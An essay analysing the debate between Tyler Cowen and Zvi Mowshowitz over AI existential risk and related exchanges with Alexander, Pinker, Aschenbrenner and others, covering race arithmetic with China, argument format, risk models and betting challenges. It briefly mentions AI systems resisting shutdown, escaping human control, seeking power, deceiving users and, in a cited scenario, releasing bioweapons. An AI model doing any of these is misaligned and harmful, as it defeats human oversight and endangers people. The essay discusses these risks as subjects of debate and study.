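Suppose that if America holds back, China builds AGI with probability *q* and nobody else does. The risk from holding back is then 0.75*q*, and the risk from racing is 0.5, so racing is safer only when *q* is greater than two thirds. If *q* is 90%, holding back carries a risk of 67.5% and America should race, but if *q* is 50%, that risk falls to 37.5% and America should wait.

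The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two risks. Someone who puts the risks at 5% and 7.5% also gets a threshold of two thirds, although the benefits of AI then weigh more heavily against the danger. If a Chinese AGI would be no more dangerous than an American one, racing cannot reduce the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz considers this case too, and supposes that people who survived a Chinese AGI might live under totalitarian rule. The argument for racing would then have to be about the quality of the survivors' future.

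The sum assumes that America would certainly win the race and that *q* is fixed, although an American halt might lower *q* by making an agreement easier or by leaving Chinese laboratories less to copy. Racing may also make both countries' AI more dangerous, which is one of Mowshowitz's main complaints about Cowen's attitude. The sum also leaves out the value of extra years of alignment research. It leaves out the benefits that Cowen expects from AI too, and counting those would strengthen the case for going ahead.

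Mowshowitz accepts that there may be no way out and that Americans should perhaps go ahead "with heavy hearts". If they do, he asks them to be honest about the size of the risk and not to treat an undefined 50% as almost zero.

### China and cooperation since 2023

In 2023 Mowshowitz was not convinced that China could make real progress in AI without imitating others. That now looks too dismissive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier and had kept most of its method secret. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and they led by some months.

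A gap that small makes it hard to argue that *q* would stay low through a long American halt. Mowshowitz may still be partly right, though. A laboratory can stay a few months behind the leader by learning from it, so we cannot infer from a small gap how quickly Chinese companies would advance with nobody to follow.

Cowen's pessimism about cooperation has held up better, though not completely. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm but was not binding. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made voluntary safety commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the United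 States refused.

Chinese officials, however, seem to have their own reasons to be careful. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. That September, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists AI escaping human control among the risks.

None of this amounts to an offer to slow down, because a government can write safety rules and race at the same time. It does give American negotiators something to work with that Cowen did not see in 2023, but China still has not promised to stop if America does.

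## The reply as a model for answering skeptics

Mowshowitz kept to the same few moves throughout his reply, so another writer could easily copy them. Somebody who wanted to answer a different skeptic in the same way would do the following:

1. Reproduce the skeptic's text and answer each passage directly below it. Readers can then see every claim in its context, and the writer cannot quietly skip the awkward parts. Mowshowitz therefore had to deal with Cowen's paragraph on China.
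2. Say plainly what is right, as Mowshowitz does about nearly every earlier technology.
3. Where the skeptic misdescribes the worriers, say so and supply a better description. Mowshowitz answered that he almost never hears worriers argue from how easy it is to destroy things. The worry he does hear is that somebody can build a dangerous thing more easily than everyone else can make sure nobody builds it.
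4. Separate the argument that needs few assumptions from the detailed scenarios, and say which one the worry rests on.
5. Finish by counting off the disagreements, so that a reader can side with the skeptic on one and with the writer on another.

The fifth step is probably the most useful, because Cowen and Mowshowitz agree about so much that a reader could finish both texts unsure what they were arguing about. The list of five makes that clear in a page.

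### What the format costs

The reply is more than twice as long as the essay it answers. Mowshowitz responds to Cowen's text in order, so small points are mixed with large ones. He mentions a strategy game, Europa Universalis, to show how little the printing press changed daily life at first, and he gives China only a few paragraphs.

Cowen seems to have missed those paragraphs or thought little of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had recently debated him in person, wrote in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023) that Cowen complained about both Alexander's reply and Mowshowitz's. Among other things, Cowen thought they had not applied historical analysis or addressed the China argument. Mowshowitz did address China, as his fourth disagreement, though his answer was short and tentative.

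The format also led Mowshowitz to guess at Cowen's views. Cowen never sets out the theory behind his essay, so Mowshowitz takes it from *Stubborn Attachments*, marking the guess with "I presume". Later he has "My Inner Tyler", his imagined version of Cowen, explain why details don't matter, and then disagrees with that explanation. If these guesses are wrong, he has refuted views Cowen doesn't hold. He does ask Cowen good questions, such as what counts as a "specific scenario", but they are scattered through the text and easy to ignore. He never asks what would change Cowen's mind. If Cowen had answered, for example, that he would start to worry if AI systems resisted being shut down, both men could have watched for that.

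Mowshowitz is mostly courteous, with lapses. He sums up Cowen's passage on China as "Too late, it's happening, you can't stop it and it's good actually", and asks whether the important thing is which monkey gets the banana first.

Comments from Mowshowitz's readers are the only evidence of whether the reply persuaded anyone, and people who comment on his blog are not a random sample. One was delighted to have the pieces of his argument in one place, and in answer to a specific opponent. Another expected to change their view "slightly but meaningfully" after digesting the post. A self-described agnostic said Mowshowitz's posts were too long to respond to and wished he and Cowen would have a conversation, since both seemed to be exaggerating a bit. One reader still thought Cowen was probably right, because he had a lot of evidence while the other side had interesting thought experiments. On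 LessWrong, one commenter took Cowen's essay as a sign that people worried about AI risk had failed to explain their views to anyone outside their own circle.

Mowshowitz later proposed a theory of why these debates go badly, which he called "The Dial of Progress". He argued that people imagine a single dial for all technology, and assume that anyone who wants less of one thing wants to turn everything down. On EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, he blamed this assumption for the shallowness of the argument about extinction. If he is right, the second step of his method matters more than it seems, because someone worried about AI has to show that he likes progress before a reader like Cowen will listen. But the theory is a guess about motives, and some skeptics may just think the arguments for doom are weak.

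### A shorter reply and a more practical one

Alexander attacked one inference and gave it a name, which is easier to remember than five disagreements. One LessWrong reader was glad to "have a handle for it now". Alexander also guards against a likely misuse of hindsight. He expects that in most futures AI turns out fine and Cowen gently teases him for being silly, and he tells readers not to let Cowen do this, since a good outcome would not make the reasoning sound. But the target of a short attack can say he never made the argument. Cowen said this, and it would have been harder to say if Alexander had printed Cowen's whole essay.

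Aschenbrenner wrote for Cowen more than for the worriers. In a footnote, he said that he was aiming for persuasion, "not LessWrong karma!" He had reason to expect Cowen to listen. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the same post in which he dismissed Alexander's piece, Cowen had written that "Leopold continues to be good on this topic."

The reply begins with Covid, when one loud camp wanted lockdowns forever and another wanted to let the virus spread unchecked. Aschenbrenner thinks the sensible course was to speed up vaccines while people wore masks and kept their distance. For AI, he proposes an equally urgent program of alignment research, with outside auditors to test powerful new models. Laboratories could proceed unless the auditors found that a model could do catastrophic damage, such as by building bioweapons, and it failed its safety checks. They would then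 hold the model back until they had fixed the problem.

Cowen had asked for historical reasoning, so Aschenbrenner compares AGI to nuclear weapons and recalls how close the Cold War came to accidental disaster, once because of stray geese. He concludes that America must both beat China and be able to control what it builds. He agrees with Cowen that no specific scenario deserves much weight. He gives his own estimate only in a footnote, where, after the warning "look away, Tyler!", he puts the chance of existential catastrophe in 20 years at about 5%.

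Aschenbrenner also uses Cowen's record against him. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of early AGI made his head hurt and that nobody could predict it. He then changed his mind about AI progress, and Aschenbrenner wonders why anyone should trust the same agnosticism about the danger. Many of the people who had foreseen the progress were building the systems, and they were worried. That is a decent reason to listen to them, but correctly predicting how fast a technology will improve is only weak evidence of being right about whether it will escape control.

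Aschenbrenner ends by asking Cowen for his own proposals. That is a better question than any in Mowshowitz's reply, because people can answer it without first agreeing on the odds of catastrophe. One of Mowshowitz's readers had asked what an ordinary person should do, and Mowshowitz's post offers little help. But Aschenbrenner makes agreement easier by accepting the race with China, which Mowshowitz considers one of the main dangers. Aschenbrenner also assumes that enough money and talent can solve alignment in time.

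### Alexander and Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker has been skeptical of AI doom since at least 2018. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Cowen quoted him as saying that the worriers pile one dubious assumption on another, and added that his own view was close to Pinker's.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called the worriers "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined. He thought debates with an audience vote reward zingers and do little to establish the truth. He apologized for any offense, called Alexander's integrity inspiring and denied ever calling him names. He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, but said attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

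Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered four arguments from this letter in order, quoting each one first. The format is close to Mowshowitz's but covers only the passages that matter. Pinker's first argument was an objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

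Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually pass us. He said his argument needs nothing more complicated. He added that abilities tend to rise together in people, in other animals and across generations of AI. He also reviewed Pinker's forecasts. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids.

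This is strong evidence against Pinker's forecasts, but it doesn't refute his point about experiments. A system that can check its own proofs may advance quickly in mathematics and still have to wait months to learn what a drug does to patients.

Alexander's tone was far from Mowshowitz's. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said that seeking truth was never his reason for proposing the debate. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence, and watch him squirm. He was partly joking, but a skeptic who reads that has a good excuse to defend himself instead of thinking about GPT-6.

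Pinker (2026) used the taunt as the first heading of his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in Quillette. He opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander coauthored. In one of its endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and drones kill the survivors. Alexander had just said that his argument needed only rising intelligence, but Pinker was entitled to begin with about the most detailed scenario available because Alexander had helped write it. Mowshowitz's fourth step specifies which argument a skeptic should answer, but someone worried about AI risk who also publishes a vivid scenario can expect people to answer the scenario.

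In the satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in Rand's voice and found "more evasion than quarrel". In this account, both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban, and they differ only about what kind of thing AI is. A list of disagreements like Mowshowitz's might have made that clear in September.

Even patient argument may not move people far. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics study and discuss the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were small, but they had much more time and goodwill than two bloggers trading posts.

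### Cowen asks for a model

On Roberts's podcast in May 2023, Cowen asked people worried about AI for a mathematical model of how it would become an existential risk. LessWrong readers weren't sure what would satisfy him. One knew of arguments structured so that philosophers could identify which premise they rejected, and asked whether anyone had written something similar for economists. Another thought a fair request would call for equations only on the technical questions, noting that physicists can model a nuclear explosion but nobody has an equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb.

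The best-known argument with numbered premises is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and acts toward goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
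| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control | 40% |
| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In August 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned his argument into an interactive model, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, where users can enter their own probabilities and see how the result changes.

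That helps show where two people disagree. If a reader changes only the third figure from 40% to 80%, the answer doubles. But somebody has to supply the 40%, and Cowen complained that nobody has good grounds for doing so.

The economist Charles Jones addressed a question closer to Cowen's own field in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual income per person. A program that removed only half of that risk would be worth $50,000 a person. Jones concludes that large spending on safety can make sense even for people who care only about themselves.

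Jones also takes the risk as an input. If the risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, the $100,000 becomes $1,000. His paper is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 1% risk is too small to bother with. But Cowen had asked why he should believe the 1%, and neither model supports that number.

An epidemiologist can measure how fast a virus spreads and put that number into a model, but nobody has measured how often very powerful AI systems take control, because nobody has built one. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how often current models deceive their users. They would still need a theory to infer the risk of extinction from those measurements, and the two sides are arguing about that theory.

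### Cowen asks for a trade

By the summer of 2026, Cowen was asking pessimists what they had done with their money. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he urges them to buy puts, contracts that pay off when prices fall. If they answer that markets are bad at pricing remote risks, he says they have even more reason to buy, presumably because the puts will be cheap. He has also collected bad excuses for not betting against the market. To people who ask why they should have to gamble, he replies that anyone with their views would be hedging.

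The political writer Matthew Yglesias took up the challenge in September. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) says most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI was bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. The investor who really disagrees with them is the one who thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

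Mowshowitz predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied, and Cowen had already explained why in his August post. There, Cowen calls long positions, which gain when prices rise, "easy bets", because a person can be totally wrong and still earn a normal return. He is right that owning Nvidia shares is poor evidence for a belief in extinction. But buying puts, which gain when prices fall, is a poor test too, because someone can sincerely fear extinction and have no reason to buy them. Suppose an investor expects AI to make stocks soar for ten years, with a 20% chance that it then kills everyone without warning. Her puts would be worthless during those ten years, and if everyone died, nobody could collect.

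Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who expect the trouble to come slowly. Someone who expects a frightening accident, a panic and a government crackdown on AI companies, with most people surviving, ought to own some put options or explain why they don't.

Other prices have a similar limitation. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, asset prices should show it. Long-term interest rates are a natural price to check. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect to be dead, so either belief should push rates up. Low rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither. High rates would not show which of the two they expected, and in either case investors can be wrong about something that has never happened.

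The economist Bryan Caplan bets directly on whether the world will end. He pays a worrier now, and the worrier pays him back double later if the world hasn't ended. In Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he describes a new bet that will double his money in less than four years, compared with twelve for an earlier one. He adds that worriers who were sincere would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years.

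For someone worried about doom, Caplan's bet is a loan at roughly 19% a year. The end of the world would cancel a bank loan too, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should turn Caplan down, however likely they think doom is.
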